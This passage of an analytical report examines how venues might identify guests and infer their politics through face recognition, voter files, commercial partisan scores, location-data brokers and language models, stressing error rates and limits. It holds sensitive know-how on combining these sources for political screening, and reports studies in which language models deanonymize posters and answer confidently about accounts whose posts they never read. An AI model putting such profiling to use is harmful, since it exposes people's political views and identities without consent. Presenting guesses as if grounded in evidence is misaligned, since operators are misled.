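Some people in a crowd are also more likely than others to trigger false alerts. Grother reports how often a 2023 algorithm falsely matched strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women of 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. One-to-many searches can show similar gaps. When each algorithm's threshold was set to produce a false positive in about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women, one algorithm produced them in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

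Choosing a better product can narrow these gaps. NIST (2019) found that some algorithms did not show such high false positive rates for particular groups in one-to-many searches, and that the most equitable were also among the most accurate. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even in excellent photographs. The gaps may arise because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Misses depend more on the camera. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height sees very tall and very short guests at an angle. A venue can fix the lights and move the camera, but it can do little about false positives except raise the threshold or change the algorithm.

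The make-up of the watchlist also affects who is falsely matched. Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group, 1 in 10 million within the larger, and zero between the two. If the operator searches for 1,000 unlisted people from each group, the smaller group gets about 200 false positives and the larger about 8. Similarly, if most people on a watchlist of a political movement were young women from one ethnic community, unlisted guests from that community would probably trigger most of the false alerts, even if the organiser had no interest in ethnicity.

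### A crowd of 20,000

Suppose 20,000 people attend a concert and 30 of them are on the venue's watchlist. The system finds 95 per cent of those 30 and raises one false alert for every 1,000 other guests. Both rates are assumptions. The detection rate is well below the best NIST results, to allow for a moving crowd. The false alert rate is what a watchlist of 1,000 faces would produce with a false match rate of one in a million.

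The system finds 28 or 29 of the listed guests and misses one or two. The other 19,970 guests produce about 20 false alerts. A guard who receives an alert therefore has roughly a 59 per cent chance of facing the right person, even though the system is correct for 99.9 per cent of the crowd. The chance is this low because only 0.15 per cent of the guests are on the list, so a tiny error rate among everyone else produces nearly as many alerts as the real matches.

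If only three listed people came, the system would still raise about 20 false alerts, and only about one alert in eight would be right. If the venue could cut false alerts to one per 10,000 guests without missing more of the 30, about 93 per cent of alerts would be right. Better cameras or a shorter list might make this possible. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alerts, but the system would find fewer listed people.

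Twenty false alerts are manageable if a guard can settle each one by looking at an identity document. But some watchlists don't contain names. According to eConnect's *Real Time Banned Individual Detection*, a venue can enrol a banned person from a snapshot of the face, with "No name or ID required." A guest wrongly flagged by such a system can't clear up the mistake with a driving licence, because the watchlist has no name to compare it with. A guard at a busy gate, who may well be tired, untrained and short of time, has to judge whether two photographs show the same stranger. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at this, especially people in those conditions.

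### Gates, cameras and stored faces

Speed is not much of an obstacle. The National Academies report that "smart" entry gates are replacing metal detectors at sports venues and letting crowds in faster. A gate that passes about 40 people a minute admits one every second and a half, and ten such gates could admit 20,000 people in 50 minutes. When Hill went to the Rangers game with a banned lawyer, a guard reached them at the bag check, so the conversation after an alert is probably the slow part.

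Some systems store the faces of people who are not on any list. eConnect's *Facial & License Plate Recognition for Stadiums & Arenas* says the company's product stores "every single face that enters your venue" and runs on a stadium's existing cameras. It names SoFi Stadium, near Los Angeles, as a site where the system enrols every arriving face automatically. This is a vendor's sales page, so it is good evidence of what the company sells but weaker evidence of how the stadium uses it. The page also describes a "sold-out event" with just over 30,000 guests, although the stadium seats about 70,000.

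Enrolling a face in this sense means storing a template and a picture with the time and place. It does not supply a name, although staff can add one later. If a guest gets into an argument in June and shows identification, staff could search the archive for that face and find the person's visits in March and April. eConnect also offers "association mapping", which records who enters with whom and how often, and suggests using it to detect fraud, gangs and criminal networks. An organiser interested in a political movement could use the same records to find the companions of a known member, but arriving together is weak evidence of shared opinions, since the companions may be relatives, colleagues or people who share a car.

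Recognizing a person at the gate can also allow staff to start tracking them inside. WIRED reported in 2026 that the cameras at Madison Square Garden's guest entrances feed an eConnect face recognition system. After an alert, separate software from Genetec lets staff follow the person from camera to camera without needing to know their name.

### What the ticket already reveals

Organisers can usually get names more cheaply from ticket accounts than from a camera. An account typically includes the buyer's name, email address and payment details, which staff can check before the event, as the DeploraBall's hosts appear to have done. If the buyer is the person who turns up, scanning their face does little more than confirm their identity.

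Face recognition is more useful when the guest is not the account holder. A buyer may bring friends or pass a ticket on, and someone who expects to be refused can ask somebody else to buy. In all these cases, face recognition can match the person at the gate to a watchlist entry or an earlier visit, but it can name companions only if the venue has their faces on file with names attached.

Face ticketing builds such a file, because fans who enrol link their faces to their ticketing accounts. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, fans at some American football stadiums do this by sharing a photograph with Ticketmaster. ASIS International's *NFL Stadiums to Use Facial Recognition* reported in August 2024 that 35,000 fans had enrolled in the Cleveland Browns' voluntary programme. But fans who worried about being refused entry would have good reason not to join, so a file of volunteers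 is likely to leave out many of the people a political screener would want to find.

A collection of that size also produces false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, an unenrolled guest would have about a 3.4 per cent chance of matching at least one of 35,000 enrolled fans. In a crowd of 10,000 unenrolled guests, the system would give about 340 an enrolled fan's name. An operator could reduce that number by searching only the fans who hold tickets for that event, or by using a stricter match threshold. These mistakes could be harder to notice than false watchlist alerts, because a wrong name in a visit log does not prompt a guard to check it.

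Venues can also get more names without using faces. At the Intuit Dome, the Los Angeles Clippers' arena, the operator allows only one digital ticket per phone. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition comes to the fairway with US Open deployment* reports that the chief executive says this provides more data and allows more personal service. The rule makes it harder for one buyer to bring in three people the venue knows nothing about.

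### Searching the open web

Of these methods, only open-web face search might name a guest who has never dealt with the venue. These services have already collected faces from public web pages, so the user needs only a photograph of the guest. Besides PimEyes, Grother lists EyeMatch and Lenso as examples.

The result is a link, and a person or another program still has to find a name on the page. In Grother's illustration, the label on a stored face might be "Bob on LinkedIn", or it might only record that this was the third face in a photograph of a royal wedding. A staff profile with one portrait is easy to interpret, but with a group photograph that has six names in the caption, the user could match the right face and still pick the wrong name. The service is also much better at finding people with a public presence, such as politicians, journalists and campaign staff, than at finding a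 voter who rarely posts photographs.

The size of the collection makes false matches a more serious problem than on a watchlist. Against a billion faces, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand wrong matches per search, so a service needs a far stricter threshold or a person to sift the results. Grother describes how a search with Clearview's police product may return nothing at the initial threshold. The investigator can then lower the threshold and receive two possible matches, which are only leads to check against other information. Staff at a gate have seconds for checks that may take an investigator days. Open-web search is therefore more practical for checking a few guests, or for preparing a watchlist in advance, than for naming a whole crowd as it arrives.

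Access depends on the service. Clearview agreed in a 2022 settlement with the ACLU not to give most private businesses in the United States access to its database, so an arena could not ordinarily become a customer. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022 that anyone could subscribe to PimEyes for about $30 a month. The service's rules allowed users to search only for themselves or for people who had consented, but the company relied largely on users to comply. A venue that searched for its guests without asking would break such a rule, though the service might have no way of knowing. The law on scraping (automatically copying material from websites) further limits these companies.

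Smart glasses make the camera less conspicuous. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, sent video from a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a computer, which searched for the faces on PimEyes, an existing search service, and used a language model to extract names from the results. They demonstrated the system on strangers but did not release it. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning its own recognition feature, known internally as Name Tag. The options included recognising the wearer's contacts or people with public accounts on Meta's services, but not everyone the wearer might meet. Such a feature would be of limited use to a guard screening a queue of strangers. Guards could also connect their glasses to the venue's own watchlist. The false alert calculation would be the same as for a fixed camera, but the picture would be less steady.

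## Finding a person's politics in records, posts and purchased data

An operator who has identified a guest still needs evidence of the guest's politics. Some is recorded in party registrations, donations and signed petitions held by election offices or campaign regulators. Some is expressed in posts, follows and photographs from rallies. The rest is inferred by companies or computer models from other facts, such as age, address, purchases or places visited. Party registration is the most dependable evidence, but only 42 per cent of registered American voters have declared a party. Companies sell estimates for most of the others, but these are often wrong.

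### Party registration, donations and petitions

USAFacts' *Voter lists* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that compiles government data, reports that every state and Washington, D.C., keeps voters' names, addresses and dates of birth. Thirty-two states and D.C. also record party affiliation. USAFacts' *How many voters have a party affiliation?*, updated in November 2026, counts 212 million registered voters. About 46.1 million are Democrats, 39.4 million are Republicans and 4.2 million belong to smaller parties. Another 42.5 million are registered without a party in states that record one. Nearly all of the remaining 80 million live in states that do not register voters by party, such as Texas, Georgia and Michigan.

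Party registration is also becoming less informative. The two main parties' share of registrations fell from 67.5 per cent in November 2024 to 64.8 per cent in July 2026, according to Ballot Access News' *Major Party Share of Registration Drops Below 65%* (2026).

The records are also inconsistent. USAFacts' *Analyst Notes* (2026) had to reconcile 31 formats to compare the figures. In some states "Independent" means the voter has no party, while in others it is the name of a party. The American Independent Party of California has nearly 979,000 registered members, some of whom may have meant to register with no party.

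Access to voter lists varies by state. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal body that advises states on running elections, notes that public records laws often cover these lists, but that most states prohibit their commercial use. Its *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024) gives the details by state. Arizona lets the public visit local election offices to inspect a list that includes party preference, birth year, occupation and voting history, but only for non-commercial purposes. Arkansas sells a list to anyone, but it contains only names, addresses and precinct numbers. USAFacts reports that by February 2026 the Justice Department had sued 29 states and D.C. for withholding lists that include private details.

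Voter lists show whether a person voted and, in some states, which party's primary they chose. They don't show how anyone voted, because the ballot is secret.

Donation records show actual support, but for far fewer people. Federal campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the reports online. Most Americans never appear in them, so a screener can't infer a guest's politics from their absence. A donor's motive can also be unclear, since some executives give to both parties to stay on good terms with whoever wins.

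Petitions are weaker evidence of a person's politics, because a signature may mean only that the signer thought a question or candidate deserved a place on the ballot. Some states release the signatures and others restrict them. Private organisations can also keep lists of signers, as Madison Square Garden did with people who signed a letter supporting its operating permit.

### How a commercial voter file is built

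Campaigns want to know the likely party of every voter, including those in Texas, so vendors sell national voter files with the gaps filled in. *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018) describes how vendors build them. A vendor starts by combining the state rolls, which became much easier after a 2002 federal law required each state to keep a single computerised list. It then compares the result with databases of nearly all adults that credit bureaus and other businesses maintain, and adds people who appear only in those databases as unregistered adults. The vendor also adds consumer data from sources such as magazine subscriptions, according to Pew Research Center (2018), which published the study.

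Each comparison requires record linkage, which means deciding whether two records describe the same person. A Robert Jones at one address and a Bob Jones at another may be one man who has moved, or two different men. A vendor that requires names, addresses and birth dates to match closely will miss many true matches, while a more lenient vendor will find more people but attach some facts to the wrong ones.

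The vendor or a political party then uses a model to estimate each person's politics. The Michigan Democratic Party says most of its models start with surveys or answers that campaign workers collect from voters. Staff match respondents to the voter file, consumer data, primary history and donor databases. An algorithm looks for patterns that distinguish Democratic supporters from other respondents, then applies them to everyone else in the file. Republicans use similar methods. The California Republican Party's *Modeled Scores* describes a national party database that gives every registered voter in the state scores from 0 to 1.

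The score estimates the probability that a voter with a given set of recorded facts supports the Democrats. The Texas Democratic Party's *TDP VAN Targeting Scores* gives the example of 100 voters with a score of 64, about 64 of whom should prefer Democrats to Republicans. This helps a campaign decide which doors to knock on, but an organiser who treated all 100 as Democrats would misclassify about 36 of them, even if the scores were accurate. The expected error falls to 5 per cent only among voters who score 95. The Texas party also warns that its score does not predict how strongly people support a party or whether they would call themselves independent.

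Some vendors and researchers turn the scores back into labels. The dataset paper *DomainDemo* (2025) followed the vendor TargetSmart's recommendations, classing people as Republicans if their probability of voting Democratic was below 0.35, as Democrats if it was above 0.65, and as independents in between. An "independent" in such a file may be a committed partisan whose score fell in the middle range. TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data* says that the company marks its party predictions as "Modeled" and that they may be inaccurate. A venue that bought the data second-hand might not see that warning.

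Vendors can also score people's political views. Murmuration, a US organisation that supplies voter data, surveyed 8,002 registered voters online in December 2025 to build a model that predicts who would agree that voting should be as easy as possible. It used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It held back 1,543 responses to test the model. The model scores all registered voters in the country, roughly 26,000 people for each survey respondent.

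The crudest models use little more than demographics. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) describes how researchers used survey averages for voters' age group, gender and race to estimate a party for those registered with neither. A venue that relied on such estimates would be sorting its guests partly by race. The method can be reasonable for studying thousands of people at once, but it is a poor way to judge one person. *Identity isn't everything* (2025) found that demographics predicted party very well for some groups, such as Black Democrats. For others, such as Hispanic Republicans, predictions improved when the researchers also knew how strongly people identified with a group.

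### Checking the estimates

The benchmark test is still the 2018 Pew study. Igielnik and colleagues sent five vendors the names, addresses, birth dates and other details of 3,985 members of a nationally representative survey panel. The vendors looked for each person in their files and returned what they had, including a party. The researchers compared each person's listed party with the one that person had named in the survey.

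On average, a vendor found 69 per cent of the panel (range 50 to 79 per cent). Among the people found, the party listed in the file matched the person's own answer 67 per cent of the time (range 59 to 76 per cent). Guessing at random between the two parties would have been right about half the time. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a typical vendor would find and correctly label about 46 per cent of the people a client asked about.

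Accuracy varied by political affiliation. The most accurate file correctly identified 85 per cent of Democrats but 70 per cent of Republicans, partly because most Black Americans support or lean towards the Democrats, which makes them easier to predict. An organiser who wanted to exclude Democrats would therefore recognise a larger share of its targets than one who wanted to exclude Republicans. Another file classed 20 per cent of its matched panelists as independents, although only 3 per cent said they leaned towards neither party.

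Vendors also had more trouble finding younger people and those who had recently moved. Fifty-nine per cent of panelists aged 65 and over appeared in all five files, compared with 22 per cent of those under 30 and 14 per cent of people who had moved in the past year. A typical concert crowd is younger than the country as a whole, so a venue could expect more of its guests to be missing from the files than the averages suggest. The venue would also usually know less about its guests than the Pew researchers knew about their panel, since a ticket account may lack a date of birth.

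The survey dates from late 2016, and vendors have had years to improve their data and models. ANES (2022), the codebook for a long-running academic election survey, still cautioned other researchers that errors in vendor files and in matching people to them might be common, though this warning is not a measured error rate.

*Is Texas actually a blue state?* (Morris, 2025) examines estimates from the vendor L2, which assigned 8.2 million Texans to the Democrats and 6.6 million to the Republicans, although the state reliably votes Republican. The estimates draw on surnames, addresses, ages and the primaries people vote in. Primary voting is by far the best of these clues, but only 41 per cent of the electorate had ever voted in one. Newer L2 figures, reported in March 2026 by the political news site IVN (2026), show the same pattern, with 47.5 per cent Democrats and 37.4 per cent Republicans.

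Most of the discrepancy comes from turnout, since about 80 per cent of the estimated Republicans voted in 2024 but only 59 per cent of the estimated Democrats did. But even among people who voted, 47 per cent of those with an estimated major party were labelled Democrats, while Kamala Harris won only 43 per cent of the two-party vote. Morris concludes that a good proportion of the supposed Democrats must have voted for Donald Trump, especially in the Rio Grande Valley, where a model that relies on surnames probably exaggerates Democratic support. The share of wrong labels could be much larger than the four-point gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a statewide total.

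### Phones at a rally

Location data can show where someone has been even if they never posted about it or signed anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the trade in this data in complaints against two data brokers, and both cases ended in orders restricting the companies. The complaints are allegations, but they quote the companies' marketing and internal emails.

The process starts with the advertising identifier, a code that a phone's operating system assigns so that marketers can recognise the device. When an app has advertising space to fill, it can send the identifier to an automated auction, along with the phone's coordinates if the owner has turned on location sharing. Bidders see this information before they bid. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint*, the broker Mobilewalla kept the data even when it lost the auction, which the auctions' terms forbade.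 Mobilewalla estimated that about 60 per cent of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from such auctions.

A broker with enough stored location data can draw a boundary around the site of a past rally and list the identifiers of phones that were inside it during the event. Clients can use this list, called an audience segment, to target advertisements, or they can combine it with other records. The FTC says Mobilewalla made segments of people who had attended political rallies and protests. The company also drew boundaries around polling places and state capitols, and often identified visitors' home addresses from where their phones were in the evening. It advertised that it could tell whether someone had attended any political rally in the previous five years.

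The FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc* describes a data broker that offered more than 1,100 segments, including "Political Activist", "Likely Republican Voter" and "Likely Democrat Voter". The company said it based the Republican segment on attendance at Republican-focused events and at events and venues connected with conservative topics. A customer could submit a single phone's identifier and receive every segment attached to it. The company claimed to have put more than 250 million identifiers in at least one segment.

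An identifier does not include a name, but the FTC says other brokers sell services that connect identifiers to names, addresses and phone numbers. Gravy Analytics encouraged businesses to add its data to their own customer records, and claimed to recognise 60 per cent of customers when a company did so. An arena with a ticketing app might find that useful, although neither complaint describes an arena doing it. The most recent location data that Gravy Analytics delivered in batches covered the previous 48 hours, so the service would be better suited to labelling ticket accounts in advance than to screening people in a queue.

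Like photographs of a march, such a segment can include reporters and bystanders, and it leaves out supporters who kept location sharing off or stayed at home. Errors of several metres are normal in phone locations, even outdoors. Gravy Analytics told customers that signals should have at least five decimal places, enough to specify a position to within about a metre, but more decimal places don't make the phone's measurement more accurate.

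Brokers can then use the location data to make further guesses about people. In June 2020 Mobilewalla published a report on people who had protested over the death of George Floyd, with overall figures for their race, gender and home cities. The company estimated race by checking which places of worship the phones had been taken to before. An employee explained in an email that African-American churches "indicate you are likely black". An organiser who used the resulting profile to judge someone's politics would be relying on assumptions about why the person was at the protest and why they went to church.

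### Posts, follows and language models

Social media can supply direct statements of opinion. The platforms hold the full record, while outsiders see only what users have made public. This material is plentiful for some people and absent for others, and some of it becomes inaccessible over time. Of 1,901 Twitter accounts that volunteers shared with researchers in 2018, only 1,384 were still accessible under the same name when another team checked them for a 2025 study.

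Many people also post under pseudonyms, which used to offer some protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models with web access could work out who wrote a set of posts. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the identifying details. The system named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish a link to their real name are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide.

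Several experiments have also tested whether language models can infer people's politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,511 members of Debate.org who had described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. They also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labelled by each user's popularity in a conservative or a Democratic discussion group.

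The researchers reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of each group it finds. Guessing would score 0.5. From a single Debate.org argument, GPT-4o scored 0.647, slightly better than the 0.612 of the best conventional classifier. Combining its most confident judgments about each person raised the score to about 0.75 for posts about politics and 0.685 for posts on other subjects. On Reddit the corresponding figures were 0.829 and 0.799. Religion, science and health were among the more revealing subjects, while sport, music and fashion were less revealing. The five human annotators used to check the Reddit labels were right 85 per cent of the time on average, so the models were not obviously better than people at identifying a person's politics.

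The test was easier than screening a crowd because the researchers had labeled everyone tested as a Republican or a Democrat, and the Reddit users were people whose comments fellow partisans had approved of. A model that has to choose between two parties will assign one to a guest who supports neither.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to vetting a guest list. The researchers gave the models only the account names of the 1,384 volunteers, most of them outside the United States, and asked for each person's age, gender, social class and politics. Politics was the hardest to infer. GPT-4o chose correctly among liberal, moderate and conservative for more than half of the accounts, and another OpenAI model, o3, for fewer than half. Random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of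 the time, but calling everyone moderate might have matched or beaten GPT-4o, because the researchers had merged "somewhat liberal", "moderate" and "somewhat conservative" into one group. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising conservatives.

The same team created 48 artificial accounts, and X suspended 21 of them. The models still gave answers for the suspended accounts, though only a name and a profile picture remained visible. An operator who saw only the answer would not know that the model had read no posts. Guessing from a profile picture raises the separate problem of predicting politics from appearance.

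The advertisements a person is shown can also indicate their politics. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) found that many ordinary interests that advertisers can still target are effective proxies for political affiliation. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues gave a model the Facebook advertisements shown to 891 Australian volunteers over up to two years. The model picked the right party preference from five options for 41.6 per cent of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Its F1 score, which gives each option equal weight, was only about 26 per cent, so it probably did well mainly on the most common answers.

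Six human judges working from single browsing sessions were right 25 per cent of the time, and six models were right between 25 and 32 per cent of the time. The newest models did no better than the older ones on party, which suggests that the advertisements contained too little information for a more capable model to do much better. Today's models are stronger than any in these experiments, but they face the same limit when a guest has left few political traces. A venue also would not normally see the advertisements shown to a guest.

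Models mainly reduce the labour of vetting. Chen and colleagues calculated that their model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than human judges. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 to search for each person, and argue that the models rely on the same clues as a skilled investigator but make the work much cheaper. At that price, researching 200 applicants for a campaign dinner would cost $200 to $800, and a crowd of 20,000 would cost $20,000 to $80,000. Labour is therefore less of a barrier to screening an arena. Checking the results still takes a lot of work, though, because staff can read the posts behind a few doubtful answers but not behind thousands.

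### People who are hard to label

A political journalist may follow both parties, attend their rallies and often quote politicians, but none of this reveals how the journalist votes. A location broker could put the same phone in its Republican and Democratic segments, and a model forced to choose a party could pick the one whose campaign the journalist covered most recently. Asking the model to rate its confidence would help somewhat, because an operator could discard the least confident answers, which were no better than chance for GPT-4o in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. But a reporter's posts are full of political language, which might well lead the model to report high confidence even though it doesn't show how the reporter votes.

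Some voters register with a party they do not support. The Independent Voter Project, which campaigns for open primaries, counts 18.2 million independents in states that bar them from voting in primary elections. Where one party dominates, its primary may decide who wins office. In Washington, D.C., 76 per cent of voters are registered Democrats, and in Wyoming 78 per cent are registered Republicans. A conservative in Washington who wants a say in who runs the city has a good reason to register as a Democrat. Registration can also be a poor guide to how a state votes. Ballotpedia reports that Louisiana had more registered Democrats than Republicans, 37 to 35 per cent, but voted for Trump in 2024. Independents may explain some of that result, and the registration totals cannot show how many Democrats voted for him.

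Screening can also go wrong when two people share a name, because the party on file may be correct but belong to someone else. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), which linked LinkedIn profiles to L2's voter records, used 50 combinations of name, age and work location to find matches and dropped anyone who still matched several voters in the same year. That was acceptable in a study of large groups, but an organiser has to admit or refuse each guest, and dropping the doubtful cases would mean letting them in. A full date of birth would separate most people who share a name, but Arizona, for example, releases only the year. A father and son with the same name and address would be especially easy to confuse if the ticket account doesn't include their ages.

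Records and posts can misrepresent the politics of people who have changed their minds. A registration stays on file until the voter updates it or officials remove it, and a post can stay online after its author's opinion has changed. Research methods can also hide a change. The LinkedIn study had career data going back to 2008 but voter records only from 2018, so it applied each person's earliest recorded party to the years before. That assumption may be tolerable for measuring averages, but it would erase a switch made in 2016. USAFacts found that the Democratic share of registered voters in West Virginia fell by more than 17 percentage points in a decade, as the number of registered Democrats dropped by roughly a quarter of a million. Deaths and moves account for some of that drop, but many of the other voters presumably re-registered, and an organiser using an old copy of the voter file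 would still see them listed as Democrats.

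## Can a face alone reveal someone's politics?

An operator can use voter files, posts and location data only after identifying the person they belong to. A system that judged politics from appearance could skip that step. It would start with the same face template as a recognition system, but would put the template's numbers into a formula that estimates how liberal or conservative the person is, rather than compare them with stored faces. Checking the person's identity at the gate would not reveal errors in that estimate.

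The best-known evidence that guesses about a person's politics from their face can beat chance comes from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University. His studies measure political views on a liberal–conservative scale more than party affiliation. Critics question whether his method detects political views from faces themselves or only from the way people pose for photographs. The EU has banned using biometric data to infer political opinions.

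### A million profile photographs

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) analysed pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Most came from a dating website and the rest from Facebook, and everyone had stated their political views. Software cropped each picture tightly around the face, and an open-source facial recognition network converted it into a template of 2,048 numbers. Kosinski then fitted a logistic regression, which weights each number so that the weighted total best separates liberals from conservatives. He tested the model only on people he had not used to fit it.

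Given the faces of one liberal and one conservative, the model correctly identified which was which 72 per cent of the time. People manage about 55 per cent on similar tasks. Part of the model's success came from age, gender and ethnicity, because older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only pairs who matched on all three, accuracy fell to between 65 and 71 per cent, depending on the sample.

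The blog post *Facial recognition technology and political orientation* argues that 72 per cent is the chance of ranking a pair correctly when the tester already knows that one is liberal and the other conservative, not the chance of classifying one person correctly. A guard screening guests would not have that information. Kosinski also left out the dating-site users, about half of the total, who called themselves centrist, libertarian or green, chose "other", or did not know. A real crowd would include such people.

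The Princeton researcher Alexander Todorov also objected that the software might be using non-facial clues, which are common in pictures that people choose and post themselves, according to The Debrief's *Disturbing study says facial recognition can determine political affiliation*. Kosinski had tested some of these clues and found that head orientation alone gave 58 per cent accuracy, emotional expression 57 per cent, and glasses or facial hair barely more than chance. Together they reached 59 per cent, well short of the full model. But he accepted that better measurements of such passing features might explain the whole effect.

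Todorov had reason to be suspicious. Kosinski and Yilun Wang had earlier reported that software could infer sexual orientation from profile photographs. Todorov, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell reanalysed that work and found that the answers to a handful of yes-or-no questions about personal presentation did almost as well as the software, according to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*.

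### 591 faces under laboratory conditions

Kosinski's next study, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024), removed as much self-presentation as possible. It used photographs of 591 people, with an average age of 22, recruited at a private American university. They wore black T-shirts, took off jewellery, shaved any facial hair, pulled back their hair and cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe picked up no make-up. They sat upright with relaxed faces and looked straight at the camera, while the researchers checked that both ears appeared the same size. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it from hairline to chin.

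The participants also answered five questions about how they voted and how liberal or conservative they were in general, on social issues and on economic ones. The researchers subtracted the part of each person's score that age, gender and perceived ethnicity could predict. They then predicted the remainder from the face template, each time using a model fitted to the other 590 people. The predictions had a correlation of .22 with the actual values (95 per cent confidence interval .15 to .30), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave a correlation of .23, and adding the face raised it to .31.

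Kosinski and colleagues report nearly the same figure, .21, for human raters, but it comes from averaging the judgments of 11 raters, which was possible for only 145 of the faces. They recruited raters online and showed each of them five faces. A single rater's judgment had a correlation of .02 with the real scores, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Averaging eight raters gave .10. With 12 raters the correlation was .16, and with 13 it was .02, as the number of usable faces kept shrinking. The reported .21 is therefore the highest value in an unstable series, and a guard working alone would be in the same position as the single rater.

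The researchers then applied a version of the algorithm, fitted only to the white participants, to official portraits of 3,401 national politicians. Its predictions had a correlation of .13 with whether the politician's party was liberal or conservative. The figure was .15 in the United States and Canada and .08 in the United Kingdom. The model was fitted to unsmiling young adults but still had some predictive power for smiling legislators, which suggests that the laboratory result was not limited to those 591 people. Politicians are an imperfect test, though, because differences between their faces may reflect the kind of candidate each side's voters like to elect, as Kosinski and colleagues acknowledge when discussing earlier research. Ordinary supporters may not share those differences.

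### What a correlation of .22 means

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in political scores that the face accounts for, which is about 5 per cent. A more intuitive measure is how often the algorithm would pick the more conservative of two people drawn at random. If the real scores and the predictions together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve in two dimensions, the chance is

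½ + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For r = .22, the arcsine is about .222 radians. Dividing by π gives .071, so the algorithm would be right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin. With the help of age, gender and ethnicity (r = .31), it would be right about 60 per cent of the time.

By the same formula, if an operator split a crowd in half by predicted politics, about 57 guests in 100 would land in the correct half. Extreme predictions are a little more accurate. Among the tenth of guests with the most conservative predictions, roughly 65 per cent would be more conservative than the typical guest. These figures are approximate because the laboratory participants were mostly liberal and their scores did not form a neat bell curve.

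The 57 per cent is not directly comparable with the 72 per cent from 2021, because two people drawn at random may have nearly identical views, whereas each pair in the earlier study contained one liberal and one conservative. A closer comparison is with politicians paired the same way, for whom a correlation of .13 also works out at about 57 per cent.

### Head tilt and the history of face reading

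The only clear difference in the laboratory photographs was that liberals tended to have smaller lower faces. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) offer head tilt as a simpler explanation than anatomy. When someone tips their head slightly forward, the chin looks smaller and the nose and lips appear lower. The instructions told participants to keep the chin at a right angle to the body, but few people can judge that angle accurately. Andrews and colleagues suggest that a future study use a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

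Kosinski and colleagues had tried to control for pose by checking it during the session and by averaging the template of each picture with that of its mirror image. Averaging evens out a turn to the left or right, but not a tilt up or down. They concede that head orientation may have played some role but argue that it was small, because orientation correlated only weakly with politics (.10) even in the uncontrolled profile pictures. The result for politicians does not rule out the tilt explanation, since liberal and conservative politicians may also hold their heads differently for a portrait. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and an experiment with fixed heads could test it.

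Andrews and colleagues also object to the whole line of research as a revival of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face. Physiognomic reasoning helped justify slavery, and later forced sterilisation and Nazi racial laws. In the late nineteenth century the Italian Cesare Lombroso claimed that facial structure could reveal a "born criminal". Their scientific objection is that an accurate classifier shows only that the photographs contain a pattern, not what causes it. They cite a study that claimed nearly 90 per cent accuracy at identifying convicted criminals from identity photographs. In its few printed examples, the convicted men appeared to wear black T-shirts and the others white collars.

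In notes published with the 2021 study, Kosinski responded to the charge of physiognomy by calling the old theories racist and unscientific but arguing that some of their claims might still be true by accident, according to VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*. The 2024 study lists ways faces and politics could become linked. People may treat someone who looks dominant as a leader, and so shape that person's outlook. Genes or upbringing may influence both appearance and opinions, and habits such as drinking or smoking can leave marks on the skin. Kosinski and colleagues admit that some of these mechanisms may be negligible or wrong, and their experiments did not test them.

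### Danish candidates and general-purpose AI models

Working independently in Denmark, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) also found an effect, and caught one of the errors critics had warned about. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, they trained a neural network on campaign photographs from the 2017 local elections. They labelled the candidates in about 3,300 usable pictures as left-wing or right-wing by party. They converted the pictures to black and white because Danish parties use red and blue. They also excluded candidates who did not appear to be of European origin, since this small group leaned heavily left and the network could have learned to sort by ethnicity.

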